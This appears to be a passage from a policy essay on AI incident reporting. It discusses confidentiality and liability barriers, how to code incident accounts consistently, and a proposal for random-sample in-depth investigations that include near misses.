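The best evidence about an AI system is often confidential because it contains trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in the report and giving investigators fuller access on the developer's premises or through a secure connection. This protects the company, but the public has to trust findings it cannot check. Ezell and colleagues also warn that the regulators who get access may lack the expertise to use it.

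Liability gives companies a reason to write as little as possible in incident reports. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed and when engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. Matias and Zhang believe the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. Legal protection would help, though litigants still use the NTSB's findings as a guide even though they are protected. Lawmakers could protect a company's statements in an early report while still allowing it to be held liable for its conduct.

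Researchers may also find that detailed accounts vary too much to count. If one investigator writes "the nurse trusted the tool" and another writes "the display hid missing data" about the same problem, a computer will not group the two accounts together. Investigators can reduce this difficulty by adding standard codes after finishing each account. They might still disagree about the codes, as the aviators who tested HFACS did, but they could use the account as evidence in discussing them.

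### Simple codes for all, full analysis for a few

These objections mostly apply to analysing every incident. A mixed design avoids much of that work by having coders give every incident a few simple codes and investigators analyse a small number in depth. At 300 hours each, 24 full investigations would take 7,200 hours, which a small agency could manage. Transport safety already works roughly like this, since NHTSA collects short reports on many crashes and the NTSB investigates a few.

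If the agency picks those few cases only for having the worst outcomes, it will learn about disasters but very little about the everyday errors that databases code most poorly. If companies choose the cases, they will favour ones that make them look good.

A better rule would be to investigate the most serious incidents and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the agency draws 50 of the less serious incidents at random and finds that 5 involved a silenced alarm. It could then estimate that about 10 per cent of all the less serious incidents did, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 3 to 22 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, but no count of press reports can supply one like it. The same 50 investigations would also show how often the simple codes were wrong and which new ones coders need.

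The simple codes would have to distinguish "investigated and ruled out" from "not investigated", because an empty checkbox in the OECD's framework can mean either. The sample would also miss incidents that never reached the database.

The pool of cases an agency selects from also has to include near misses. In the triage case, the patient would have recovered quickly if another nurse had happened to walk past and notice something was wrong. An agency that selected cases by severity would then never have looked at the tool, the staffing or the silenced alarm.
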